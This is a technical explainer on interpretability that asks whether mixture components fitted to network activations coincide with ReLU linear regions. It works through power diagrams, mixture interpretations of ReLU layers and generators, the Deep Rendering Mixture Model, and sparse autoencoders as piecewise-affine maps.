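# Do mixture components fitted to activations match a network's own piecewise-linear regions?

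## Two ways to divide a network's activation space

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. It then passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input to the network is called an activation vector, or activation. The layer's activation space is the space of all such vectors, with one axis per number. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what trained networks compute, often starts by dividing this space into pieces small enough to describe.

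If a network's nonlinear function is piecewise linear, the weights alone divide its activation space into flat-sided cells, and inside each cell the whole network is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix and adding a single offset. Researchers can also divide the space without using the weights, by recording activations for many inputs and fitting a mixture, a statistical model whose components each cover one patch of the recorded activations. They then give the patches names such as "movies" or "emotions" and treat them as units of what the network represents. That interpretation would be better supported if the patches matched the cells, but nothing guarantees that they do, because the fitting doesn't use the weights.

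### Regions cut by ReLU units

The most familiar piecewise-linear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A unit with weight vector $w$ and bias $b$ outputs $\max(0,\, w\cdot x+b)$. The points where $w\cdot x+b=0$ form a hyperplane, which is a line if $x$ has two coordinates and a plane if it has three. On one side, the unit is on and its output is an affine function of $x$ (linear plus a constant). On the other side, it is off and outputs zero. The weights set the tilt of the hyperplane and the bias shifts it.

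A layer of $n$ units defines $n$ hyperplanes, which divide the space into convex cells called polytopes, some of them unbounded. Every point in a cell has the same units on. The activation pattern is the binary vector that records which units are on. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) call it a spline code in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*.

Two units in the plane are enough to see all of this. Let the inputs be $x$ and $y$, and let the weighted sums be $u_1=x+y-3$ and $u_2=x-y-1$. The lines $u_1=0$ and $u_2=0$ cross at the point $(2,1)$ and cut the plane into four regions, each with its own map:

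| Pattern | Where it holds | Rows of the matrix | Offset | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $x+y>3,\ x-y>1$ | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (−3, −1) | $(x+y-3,\ x-y-1)$ |
| 10 | $x+y>3,\ x-y\le 1$ | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (−3, 0) | $(x+y-3,\ 0)$ |
| 01 | $x+y\le 3,\ x-y>1$ | (0, 0) and (1, −1) | (0, −1) | $(0,\ x-y-1)$ |
| 00 | $x+y\le 3,\ x-y\le 1$ | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) | $(0,\ 0)$ |

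Switching a unit off amounts to replacing its row of the weight matrix, and its bias, with zeros. So if $D_a$ is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on in pattern $a$ and a 0 for the rest, the layer computes $D_a(Wx+b)$. The same bookkeeping works for a deep network. With $L$ hidden layers, a final linear layer, and a pattern $a$ that now covers the units of every hidden layer, the network computes

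$$f(x)=A_a x+c_a,\qquad A_a=W^{(L+1)}D_a^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots D_a^{(1)}W^{(1)},$$

$$c_a=b^{(L+1)}+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}W^{(L+1)}D_a^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(\ell+1)}D_a^{(\ell)}b^{(\ell)}.$$

The pair $(A_a,c_a)$ is the local affine map, and the set of inputs that share the pattern $a$ is a linear region. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) generalizes this description to a wide class of networks, including convolutional and residual ones, by showing that their layers take maxima of affine functions. A ReLU, for example, is the maximum of zero and $w\cdot x+b$. The input to such a network determines which affine map the network applies to it.

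A unit in a deeper layer has a straight boundary in that layer's input space, but the boundary bends in the original input space. We can add a second-layer unit to the example, with weighted sum $v=h_1+h_2-1$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the two units above. In region 10 only $h_1$ is nonzero, so the boundary $v=0$ is the line $x+y=4$. In region 11 the two outputs add up to $2x-4$, so the boundary is the vertical line $x=2.5$. In region 01 it is the line $x-y=2$. Region 00 has no boundary because $v$ equals $-1$ there. The three segments join into one continuous line with corners at $(2.5,\,1.5)$ and $(2.5,\,0.5)$, where it meets the first layer's lines. This line splits three of the four regions in two, which makes seven regions in total.

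Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Some define regions by activation pattern, as above, and others only by the function that the network computes. In one of their examples, a six-unit network has seven activation patterns. Two of the patterns occur only on sets with zero area, and the other five regions share three distinct affine functions, so two inputs can have different patterns and still go through the same map. Stargalla et al. also proved that counting regions exactly is intractable under standard assumptions, even for networks with one hidden layer.

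### The same regions as a power diagram

Described by hyperplanes, the regions look nothing like clusters. There is a second description that brings them closer. A power diagram is a division of space by distance to a set of points. Given centroids $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ and a number $r_k$ for each, its weight, the cell of centroid $k$ contains the points $x$ for which

$$\|x-\mu_k\|^2-r_k$$

is smaller than the same quantity for any other centroid. If all the weights are equal, every point simply goes to its nearest centroid, and the result is the better-known Voronoi diagram. A larger weight makes a cell grow at its neighbours' expense.

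Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, proved that a ReLU layer divides its input space into exactly such a diagram. The centroid for pattern $a$ is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, and the weight is $\|\mu_a\|^2$ plus twice the sum of their biases. A line of algebra shows why this works. Expanding the square turns the shifted distance into

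$$\|x\|^2-2\sum_{j\ \text{on in}\ a}(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

which is smallest when the sum is largest, and the sum is largest when it includes precisely the units whose weighted sums are positive. Those are the units that are on at $x$.

In the two-unit example, the centroids of regions 11, 10, 01 and 00 are $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(0,0)$, with weights −4, −4, 0 and 0. The centroid of region 11 lies outside that region. At $(2,0)$, $u_1=-1$ and $u_2=1$, so the point belongs to region 01. Its shifted distance is accordingly smaller for region 01 (2) than for region 11 (4). According to *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), a centroid in such a diagram is likely to lie outside its own polytope. A region centroid therefore differs from a cluster centre, which lies among the points in its cluster.

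For a network of several layers, *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) computes a region's centroid by multiplying the transposed Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives, here $A_a$) by a vector of ones. Each layer subdivides the cells left by earlier layers with a power diagram. The resulting division is nested, and the overall centroids and weights are no longer enough to rebuild it from the distance formula.

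### Components fitted to recorded activations

Researchers usually look for units of meaning in activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions apply everywhere in the activation space, whereas each component of a mixture covers only part of it.

In a Gaussian mixture, each activation comes from one of $K$ bell-shaped clouds, and the density of the data is their weighted sum:

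$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,C_k).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that comes from component $k$, $\mu_k$ is the component's centre, and the covariance matrix $C_k$ determines its shape and orientation. Most of a component's parameters are in $C_k$. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, have 4,096 coordinates, so a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million free entries for every component.

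Factor analysis needs far fewer parameters. It describes an activation as $x=\Lambda z+\varepsilon$, where $z$ is a short vector of hidden factors with a standard normal distribution. The columns of $\Lambda$ (the loadings) are the directions in which the factors move the activation. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent across coordinates, so its covariance $\Psi$ is diagonal, and the covariance of $x$ is $\Lambda\Lambda^\top+\Psi$. With ten factors, $\Lambda$ has 40,960 entries.

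A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) puts one such model at each centre. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, who brought this model from the 1990s to language models, write a point from component $k$ as $x=\mu_k+\Lambda_k z+\varepsilon$, which gives the component the covariance

$$C_k=\Lambda_k\Lambda_k^\top+\Psi.$$

The noise term $\Psi$ is common to all components in their version; centres and loadings are not. Fitting means adjusting all these parameters until the recorded activations are as probable as possible under the model. The probability that component $k$ produced a given activation follows from Bayes' rule and goes by the name of responsibility:

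$$R_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,C_j)}.$$

Assigning each activation to the component with the highest responsibility for it turns the soft mixture into a hard division of the space. The border between two components lies where their responsibilities are equal. When their covariances differ, this border is generally a curved (quadratic) surface, so it can only approximate the flat walls of a polytope.

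Within a component, an activation also has coordinates. The best estimate of its factors is

$$\hat z_k=(I+\Lambda_k^\top\Psi^{-1}\Lambda_k)^{-1}\Lambda_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k).$$

Rotating the loadings leaves the covariance unchanged, so the individual axes are arbitrary and only the subspace that they span has any meaning.

Geometers call a centre with a small set of local coordinates a chart, meaning a flat map of one part of a curved surface. Charts are useful here because activations for some concepts seem to lie on curved sets. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) fed Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity and looked at the activations in layer 19. Days of the week fell on a circle, years on a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. The shape also affected the model's behaviour. When they moved an activation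 step by step from one value towards the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

A circle is an example of such a set. A single Gaussian fitted to the whole circle would be centred in the middle, where there are no activations. Eight components can instead be centred at even intervals on the circle, each with a one-dimensional subspace along the tangent. No point on the circle is then further from its component's tangent line than about 8 percent of the radius, or 2 percent with sixteen components. The number of charts needed therefore depends on how sharply the set curves and how much error one accepts, and neither has any obvious connection with where ReLU units switch. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, also describe MFA as a cover of local affine charts. They object to this because, when an activation is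 the sum of contributions from several concepts, the mixture assigns the whole sum to one chart instead of separating the contributions.

### Regions before the layer and regions after it

Walker and colleagues define regions for any run of consecutive layers, always in the input space of the run's first layer. A layer in the middle of a network therefore has two sets of regions. The upstream regions come from the layers that lead up to it, and the downstream regions come from the layers that follow.

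The small network above has both divisions. In the space of its first-layer outputs $(h_1,h_2)$, region 11 of the input maps onto the open positive quadrant, region 10 onto the positive $h_1$ axis, region 01 onto the positive $h_2$ axis, and all of region 00 onto the origin. The upstream regions are sets of inputs, but their images in activation space are flat pieces of different dimensions. The downstream division is the single line $h_1+h_2=1$, where the second-layer unit switches. The part below that line contains the origin, a segment of each positive axis and a triangle of the quadrant, so it overlaps all four upstream pieces.

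A fitted component could match either division. A match with the upstream regions seems intuitively plausible, because a flat piece with an offset and a few directions is the same sort of object as a component with a centre and a subspace, and because the upstream layers determine which activations can occur. The downstream regions determine what happens to an activation next. Black and colleagues work mostly with these, and point out that a downstream pattern both identifies a region and records the path an activation takes through the later layers. But the likelihood that a mixture maximises depends only on where the activations lie, so the fitted components would follow downstream boundaries only if training had arranged the activations around them.

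### What would count as agreement

Under the strictest standard, a component matches a region only if the activations assigned to it are exactly those with one particular activation pattern. This is close to impossible across a whole layer of realistic width, because there are far more possible patterns than components. Fifteen units can produce 32,768 patterns, roughly the number of components in the largest mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted to language models, and layers in those models have thousands of units. One-to-one agreement could still occur in a small network, or in the few regions that contain most of the recorded activations.

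A component more plausibly equals a union of regions. Before anyone fitted large MFAs to language models, Black and colleagues similarly proposed that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps. Two regions that share a wall normally differ in the state of one unit. This changes only one diagonal entry in the product of matrices that makes up $A_a$, so the two regions' matrices differ by a matrix of rank one. Unless that unit has unusually large weights, the maps should be close.

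If the regions are so small that no two recorded activations share one, any grouping of the data is a union of regions. The claim that mixture components are unions of regions is therefore informative only if the components' borders coincide with region boundaries, or with dense bundles of them, more often than arbitrary borders would.

Another test, which ignores borders, is whether the local affine map stays nearly constant within a component. Black and colleagues mention a suitable measure, the Frobenius norm of the difference between two regions' matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. A component that equals a single region passes automatically, but one that equals a union of regions may fail badly because those regions can have very different maps. A component can also pass when its borders match no region's borders, because different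 patterns can produce the same map, as in the six-unit network of Stargalla and colleagues.

All of this assumes that the network has exact linear regions, which most current language models lack. Their feed-forward layers commonly use SwiGLU, which passes one linear projection of the input through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by another linear projection. Softmax attention mixes vectors from different positions in the text, in proportions computed from exponentials of the input. Normalisation layers divide each vector by a measure of its own size. None of these operations is piecewise linear, so "region" is an approximation in such a model. For smooth activation functions, Black and colleagues point to a soft version of the theory, in which each unit is on with some probability and the local maps blend into one another. Walker and colleagues treat transformers as dividing their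 input space only approximately, and work with the Jacobian at each point, which exists whether or not regions have sharp boundaries. In these models, testing whether a component matches one region or a union of regions requires a rule for where a region ends, but testing whether the local map is nearly constant only requires measuring how much the Jacobian varies among the component's activations.

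## Networks whose linear regions are mixture components

For some networks, we can write down a mixture whose components correspond exactly to the linear regions. Richard Baraniuk's group at Rice University proved several such results between 2016 and 2020. Most of them concern downstream regions. In these results, a layer's weights determine a mixture over its inputs, and the most probable component for an input corresponds to the layer's activation pattern for it. Another result concerns upstream regions in networks that generate data, where each component of the output distribution comes from one region of the network's input space.

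### A ReLU unit as a two-component mixture

A spline is a function pieced together from simpler ones, which in this case are affine. Fitting a spline normally means choosing both the pieces and the places where they meet. A max-affine spline needs only the pieces, because its value at $x$ is the largest of $R$ affine functions:

$$s(x)=\max_{r=1,\dots,R}\,(a_r\cdot x+\beta_r).$$

Every convex, piecewise-affine function is a maximum of affine functions, whose slopes $a_r$ and offsets $\beta_r$ also determine where one piece takes over from another. A max-affine spline operator stacks several such functions, one for each output coordinate. Balestriero and Baraniuk write network layers this way in *Mad Max*. A ReLU unit has two pieces, with slopes $w$ and $0$, and max-pooling over four inputs has four.

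The winning piece also has the smallest shifted distance, $\|x-a_r\|^2-(\|a_r\|^2+2\beta_r)$, as in a layer's power diagram. If every offset equals $-\tfrac12\|a_r\|^2$, the shift is zero and the winner is the piece whose slope vector is nearest to $x$. This is the assignment rule of K-means, a clustering method that represents each cluster by a centroid. For a ReLU unit, the centroids are the origin and $w$, and the rule holds only when the bias is $b=-\tfrac12\|w\|^2$.

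Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, removed this restriction by replacing K-means with a Gaussian mixture. Suppose that the input to a unit comes from one of two Gaussians with identity covariance. The "off" Gaussian has its centre at the origin and the "on" Gaussian has its centre at $w$. The prior probability of the "on" Gaussian is

$$\pi_{\text{on}}=\frac{e^{\,b+\frac12\|w\|^2}}{1+e^{\,b+\frac12\|w\|^2}}.$$

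At a point $x$, the log ratio of the two densities is $w\cdot x-\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, and the log prior odds are $b+\tfrac12\|w\|^2$. These add up to $w\cdot x+b$, the unit's weighted sum, so the "on" Gaussian is the more probable source exactly when the unit is on. The same argument works for any number of pieces, with one Gaussian centred at each slope vector.

When $w=(2,0)$ and $b=-2$, the boundary is at $x_1=1$, halfway between the centres, and the two priors are equal. Raising the bias to $-1$ moves the boundary to $x_1=0.5$ and raises the prior of the "on" Gaussian to about 0.73. With $b=1$, that prior is about 0.95 and the boundary is at $x_1=-0.5$, so the centre of the "off" Gaussian, at the origin, lies in the "on" region. The theorem therefore matches a unit's two half-spaces with the sets where each component is more probable, but a component's centre can lie outside its own set.

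### Soft assignment and smooth activation functions

Vector quantization assigns a vector to one of a few stored reference vectors. A ReLU makes a hard assignment, because its output is $u=w\cdot x+b$ multiplied by a state of 0 or 1. In the two-Gaussian mixture, the responsibility of the "on" component is the sigmoid $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Replacing the state with this responsibility gives the output $u\,\sigma(u)$, which is the sigmoid-gated linear unit that other researchers had already introduced. A unit that outputs the responsibility alone is an ordinary sigmoid unit.

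With $w=(2,0)$ and $b=-2$, the hard and soft outputs are nearly equal far from the boundary (4 and 3.93 at $x_1=3$) but differ more near it (1 and 0.73 at $x_1=1.5$, and 0 and −0.27 at $x_1=0.5$). The soft output retains information about the confidence of the assignment that the hard output discards.

Balestriero and Baraniuk also put hard and soft assignment on one scale. Let $t$ be a vector of assignment probabilities, one for each piece, and let $H(t)$ be its entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are equal. Their "$\beta$ vector quantization" chooses the $t$ that maximises

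$$\beta\sum_r t_r\,(a_r\cdot x+\beta_r)+(1-\beta)\,H(t),$$

where $\beta$ without a subscript is a number between 0 and 1. At $\beta=1$ the whole probability goes to the winning piece, and the unit is a ReLU. At $\beta=\tfrac12$ the probabilities are the responsibilities. At $\beta=0$ they are all equal, and the unit becomes linear. For a ReLU's two pieces, intermediate values produce $u\,\sigma(\eta u)$ with $\eta=\beta/(1-\beta)$. This function is swish, which its inventors had found by searching over candidate functions. The same curve follows from two Gaussians with variance $1/\eta$ if the prior odds change to match.

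Swish is also the gating function in SwiGLU, so the mixture interpretation doesn't depend on sharp regions. A smooth gate gives each of two components a responsibility (posterior probability) instead of dividing inputs into exact linear regions. The two responsibilities are equal at the boundary where a ReLU would switch.

### A whole layer

The mixture for one unit is a model of the layer's whole input vector, and every unit has a different one. A layer with a thousand units comes with a thousand models of the same vector, which can't all be right. For a single model, Balestriero and Baraniuk let all the units contribute to the input:

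$$x=\sum_j t_j w_j+\varepsilon,\qquad t_j\in\{0,1\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. This is a factorial mixture. With $n$ units it has $2^n$ components, one for each activation pattern. The centre of a component is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, which is also the region centroid in the layer's power diagram.

In general, finding the most probable pattern means comparing all $2^n$ of them. Suppose the units' states are independent in advance, with the prior probabilities from the single-unit result. Up to terms that are the same for every pattern, the log posterior of pattern $a$ is then

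$$\sum_{j\ \text{on in}\ a}u_j\;-\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ \text{both on in}\ a}}w_i\cdot w_j .$$

If the weight vectors are orthogonal, the second sum is zero. The best pattern then turns on exactly the units with positive $u_j$, as the layer does, and finding it takes one comparison per unit.

The two-unit network with weight vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ meets this condition. Its biases of −3 and −1 give the units prior probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.5. Patterns 11 and 10 therefore have priors of about 0.06 each, and patterns 01 and 00 about 0.44 each. Each of the network's four regions is exactly the set of points whose most probable source is the Gaussian for that region's pattern.

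If the weight vectors are not orthogonal, the layer and the factorial mixture can disagree. Let $w_1\cdot w_2=1$ and suppose both weighted sums are 0.5 at some point. The layer turns both units on. In the mixture, that pattern scores $0.5+0.5-1=0$, while either unit alone scores 0.5. This happens because the weight vectors overlap, so one already accounts for most of what both would explain.

Orthogonality is hard to satisfy because no more than $d$ nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, and the feed-forward layers of transformers usually have several times more units than input coordinates. Balestriero and Baraniuk tested the condition on image classifiers by penalising inner products between filters. At the highest of three learning rates, accuracy rose from 80.3 to 84.0 percent on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and from 43.6 to 46.1 percent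 on the hundred-class CIFAR100. Exactly orthogonal filters reached 61.2 percent on CIFAR100, but that network also used swish instead of ReLU, so either change could explain the gain. Better accuracy is also only weak evidence that the inputs to these layers follow a factorial mixture.

The power diagram theorem of Balestriero and colleagues implies a version without orthogonality. Keep the same $2^n$ Gaussians, with centres $\mu_a$, but give pattern $a$ a prior proportional to

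$$\exp\Big(\tfrac12\|\mu_a\|^2+\sum_{j\ \text{on in}\ a}b_j\Big).$$

The log posterior is now the sum of $u_j$ over the units that are on, whatever the weights. Every ReLU layer therefore has a matching mixture of equal-variance Gaussians, and its activation pattern is always the most probable component. But the units' states are no longer independent under the prior. In the example with overlapping weight vectors, the prior for both units being on must be $e$ times its value in the independent case.

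Some components of this mixture have no region when a layer has more units than input coordinates. The hyperplanes of its $n$ units then can't produce all $2^n$ patterns, so some components aren't the most probable at any input, though each still has a positive prior and its own cloud of points.

The components are also heavily constrained. A layer with $n$ units and $d$ inputs has $n(d+1)$ parameters, and these fix all $2^n$ centres. Balestriero and colleagues point out that changing one unit moves the centroids of many regions at once, so training can't in general adjust one region and leave the rest alone. Because of this coupling, a layer needs only one weighted sum per unit, whereas an arbitrary power diagram with as many cells would require a distance to each centroid. In a mixture fitted to activations, by contrast, each component's centre and loadings can move independently of the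 others.

### Subdivision by later layers

Balestriero and colleagues express a second layer's power diagram in terms of the original inputs, one first-layer region at a time. In a region where the first layer computes $A_a x+c_a$, each second-layer centroid $\mu$ becomes $A_a^\top\mu$, and the offset $c_a$ enters the weight. Repeating this step adds one layer at a time, and every cell stays convex.

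The second-layer unit with weighted sum $v=h_1+h_2-1$ shows how much the result varies from region to region. In the space of first-layer outputs, its "on" centroid is $(1,1)$ and its "off" centroid is the origin. The off centroid stays at the origin with weight 0 in every region. The on centroid does not stay put:

| First-layer region | Centroid for $v$ on | Weight | Boundary | Implied prior of "on" |
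|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $(2,0)$ | −6 | $x=2.5$ | 0.05 |
| 10 | $(1,1)$ | −6 | $x+y=4$ | 0.05 |
| 01 | $(1,-1)$ | −2 | $x-y=2$ | 0.27 |
| 00 | $(0,0)$ | −2 | none | 0.27 |

One unit corresponds to four different two-component mixtures, each valid in one region. In region 00 the two Gaussians coincide, so the one with the larger prior has the higher posterior probability everywhere, and the unit never turns on.

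A deep network is therefore a tree of mixtures. At each layer after the first, the patterns in all earlier layers determine which mixture applies. The theorem gives a separate mixture inside each cell rather than a single mixture for the whole input space. An MFA has no such hierarchy, since all of its components are candidates for every activation.

### Generators as continuous mixtures of factor analyzers

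The mixtures so far consist of identical round Gaussians, without the subspaces that make MFA useful for describing activations. Components with subspaces appear when the network produces the data. A deep generative network, or generator, turns a short random vector $z$, the latent, into a longer output such as an image. Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk (2020), in *Analytical Probability Distributions and EM-Learning for Deep Generative Networks*, studied generators with piecewise-affine activation functions, a Gaussian latent and Gaussian noise on the output:

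$$x=g(z)+\varepsilon,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_z),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_x).$$

The generator divides the latent space into linear regions. If $z$ lies in region $\omega$, the output is $x=b_\omega+A_\omega z+\varepsilon$, which is the equation of a factor analyzer. The offset $b_\omega$ serves as the centre, the columns of $A_\omega$ are the loadings, and the component's mixture weight is the probability that $z$ falls in $\omega$. By the paper's Proposition 1, the generator is a continuous mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) with one component for each region. "Continuous" means that neighbouring pieces join at their common boundary, which an ordinary MFA doesn't require.

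There is another difference from an ordinary MFA, where the factors of every component range over the entire space. In the generator, the factors of component $\omega$ can only take values inside $\omega$. The restriction is visible in the density of the output, from their Theorem 1:

$$p(x)=\sum_{\omega}\mathcal N\!\left(x\mid b_\omega,\ \Sigma_x+A_\omega\Sigma_zA_\omega^\top\right)\,\Phi_\omega\big(m_\omega(x),S_\omega\big).$$

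Here $m_\omega(x)$ and $S_\omega$ are the mean and covariance that factor analysis would give for $z$ if region $\omega$'s map applied everywhere. $\Phi_\omega$ is the probability that a Gaussian with that mean and covariance falls inside $\omega$. An ordinary MFA would have a fixed mixing weight $\pi_\omega$ in place of $\Phi_\omega$.

Given an output $x$, the distribution of the latent is a mixture of truncated Gaussians, one on each region. Each is a Gaussian restricted to its region, with zero probability outside it.

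A generator with one latent and one ReLU is small enough to work out by hand. Let $z$ be standard normal, let $g(z)=2\max(0,z)$, and let the noise have variance 1. The two regions are $z\le0$ and $z>0$, each with probability one half. On the off region, $A=0$ and $b=0$, so the outputs are pure noise. On the on region, $A=2$ and $b=0$. The density is

$$p(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(x\mid 0,1)+\mathcal N(x\mid 0,5)\;\Phi(2x/\sqrt5),$$

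where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The last factor makes the "on" cloud lopsided. Although its offset $b$ is zero, its mean is about 1.6, because the latent is always positive there.

The effect of the truncation shows in the probability that the unit was on when the generator produced a given output. An ordinary mixture with the same offsets, loadings and shares gets it badly wrong. A mixture that instead gives the "on" cloud its true mean and variance, 1.6 and 2.45, does much better:

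| Model | $x=-2$ | $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The generator | 14% | 81% |
| Ordinary mixture with the generator's parameters | 69% | 69% |
| Ordinary mixture with the true mean and variance | 25% | 82% |

For $x=2$, the distribution of the latent $z$ has two parts. With 81 percent probability, $z$ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and variance 0.2, restricted to positive values. Otherwise it comes from the negative half of the standard normal, where the output carries no information about $z$. So a component fitted to the outputs can approximate the cloud of outputs from one region, but its centre would estimate the cloud's mean, not the offset of the local affine map.

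The two regions in this example also produce pieces of different dimensions, a point and a half-line. Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk (2020), in *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks*, showed that the dimension of a region's image can't exceed the latent dimension or the rank that any layer retains after its off units drop out. Where the columns of $A_\omega$ are linearly independent, they form a basis for the image of region $\omega$, and the region supplies a chart whose local coordinates are the latent coordinates. MFAs usually give every component the same number of factors, so they would describe a point and a half-line with subspaces of equal dimension.

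Because the density is exact, a generator can be trained with expectation-maximization (EM), the usual algorithm for fitting mixtures. EM alternates between computing the distribution of the latent for each data point and updating the parameters. Balestriero and colleagues find all the regions by starting in one and crossing each of its walls in turn. They then cut every region into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) so they can integrate a Gaussian over it.

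The experiment used noisy points from a circle and a two-layer generator eight units wide. EM reached a higher likelihood than a variational autoencoder, which trains a second network to approximate the distribution of the latent. Here the approximation was a single Gaussian, which can't represent several separate truncated pieces. But the computation needed for EM's integration grows steeply with the latent dimension, so the method is far from workable for networks of practical size.

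The theorem does not directly cover a language model's upstream regions, which are defined by the layers leading up to a chosen layer. The inputs to those layers are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, not draws from a Gaussian, and nothing adds noise to the activations. It is still true that, for a piecewise-affine network with any input distribution, the activations are a mixture with one component per region, and each component is the affine image of the inputs in that region. The component's shape depends on those inputs and need not resemble a Gaussian.

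### The Deep Rendering Mixture Model

Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2016), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*, started from a mixture and derived a network from it. Their model describes a patch of an image as

$$I=a\,\mu_{cg}+\text{noise},$$

where $c$ is the class of the object, $g$ is a "nuisance" such as its position, $\mu_{cg}$ is a template for that combination, and $a$ is a switch that is 1 if the template is present and 0 if it is absent. To classify the patch, they look for the most probable combination of all three variables.

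With Gaussian noise, the score of a combination is $a(w_{cg}\cdot I+b_{cg})$ plus a constant. Apart from the constant, the larger of the scores for $a=0$ and $a=1$ is $\max(0,\,w_{cg}\cdot I+b_{cg})$, a ReLU. This is the same comparison as in the two-Gaussian mixture for a single unit, with a template in place of the weight vector. If $g$ is a shift in position, comparing the image with every shifted copy of a template is a convolution, and taking the best shift is max-pooling. So one layer of a convolutional network (a network that applies the same small filters at every position) finds the most probable explanation of a patch.

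The Deep Rendering Mixture Model repeats this over $L$ levels. An image starts as an abstract class template $\mu_c$, and each level adds detail by means of a matrix that depends on that level's nuisance variables:

$$\mu_{cg}=\Lambda^{(1)}_{g^{(1)}}\Lambda^{(2)}_{g^{(2)}}\cdots\Lambda^{(L)}_{g^{(L)}}\,\mu_c .$$

Every combination of class, switches and positions is one Gaussian component. There are exponentially many components, but they share the matrices, so the model needs far fewer parameters than if each component had its own template.

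Patel et al. find the best combination without trying them all by maximising over one level at a time. This relies on the identity $\max(ab,ac)=a\max(b,c)$, which holds only if $a$ is not negative. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2016) therefore stress in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Deep Rendering Mixture Model* that the intermediate templates must be non-negative. Under that condition, each inference step is a convolution followed by a ReLU and max-pooling, so the full inference is exactly a forward pass through a convolutional network.

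The most probable switches are the on/off states of the network's units, and the most probable positions are the ones its pooling operations select. All images in a linear region therefore have the same inferred switches and positions. They may still differ in class, because the network's final step compares the classes and can divide a region.

The derivation also requires the noise to tend to zero, so that one combination dominates the rest. All the complete templates must have the same length, and the offsets in the deep model must be zero. The model ties each weight vector and bias to a template, with $w=\mu/\sigma^2$ and $b=-\|\mu\|^2/2\sigma^2$ for noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Real networks don't satisfy these constraints, so Patel and colleagues drop them in a last step they call discriminative relaxation. They argue that free weights let the network compensate when the data violate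 the model's assumptions. After that step, the network still performs the same operations, but its trained weights need not correspond to any Deep Rendering Mixture Model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the non-negativity condition, which the theorem needs, by adding a penalty for negative templates. They trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, of which 100 had labels. The penalty alone reduced the test error from 13.4 to 12.3 percent. A different penalty, which pulled the predicted classes towards their overall frequencies, reduced it to 1.4 percent, and the two together reduced it to 0.57 percent. With 50 labels, the non-negativity penalty alone made the error slightly worse, so it helped mainly in combination with the other penalty. The experiment measured classification error and did not test whether the digits form clusters along region boundaries.

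### Mixtures implied by weights

None of these results comes from fitting a mixture freely to a network's activations. The weights imply a mixture only under an assumption about how the data arise, and that assumption may be wrong. For a newly initialised ReLU unit with zero bias and a weight vector of length 1, which is typical under a common initialisation scheme, the formula for the prior gives the "on" Gaussian a probability of 0.62. (By Balestriero and Baraniuk's own formula, the larger probability belongs to the active state, although they read the same numbers as favouring the inactive one.) Inputs drawn from the implied mixture would turn this unit on about 71 percent of the time, while inputs spread symmetrically around the origin would turn it on half the time, even though the unit's boundary is the same in both cases.

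A layer's weights determine only how the components compare at each point. If we multiply the densities of all the components by the same positive function of $x$ and rescale, every responsibility is unchanged, but the distribution of inputs can become almost anything. For example, the inputs could form a single round cloud centred on the unit's boundary, and nothing in their distribution would lead a fitted mixture to place a border there.

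The generator trained by EM is a partial exception, because its components are fitted to data. They still match the regions by construction, because the fitting adjusts the network's own weights and the components have no other parameters.

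## The regions that a dictionary itself creates

Researchers usually describe a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a dictionary of directions, but it also divides activation space into linear regions, because its encoder is a layer of ReLU-like units. We call these regions cells to distinguish them from the upstream and downstream regions of the network under study.

### Why an SAE is piecewise affine

An SAE turns an activation $x$ into a code $z=\rho(Wx+b)$, and the code into a reconstruction $\hat x=Vz+c$. Each entry of the code belongs to one hidden unit, or latent, and the matching column of $V$ is that latent's direction in the dictionary. Most SAEs use one of three functions for $\rho$. ReLU keeps the positive entries, JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold $\tau$, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest. All three set the other entries to zero.

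As Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, point out, each of these functions does nothing more than select. If $S$ is the set of latents that survive at $x$, and $P_S$ is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each of them, then

$$\hat x=V P_S(Wx+b)+c .$$

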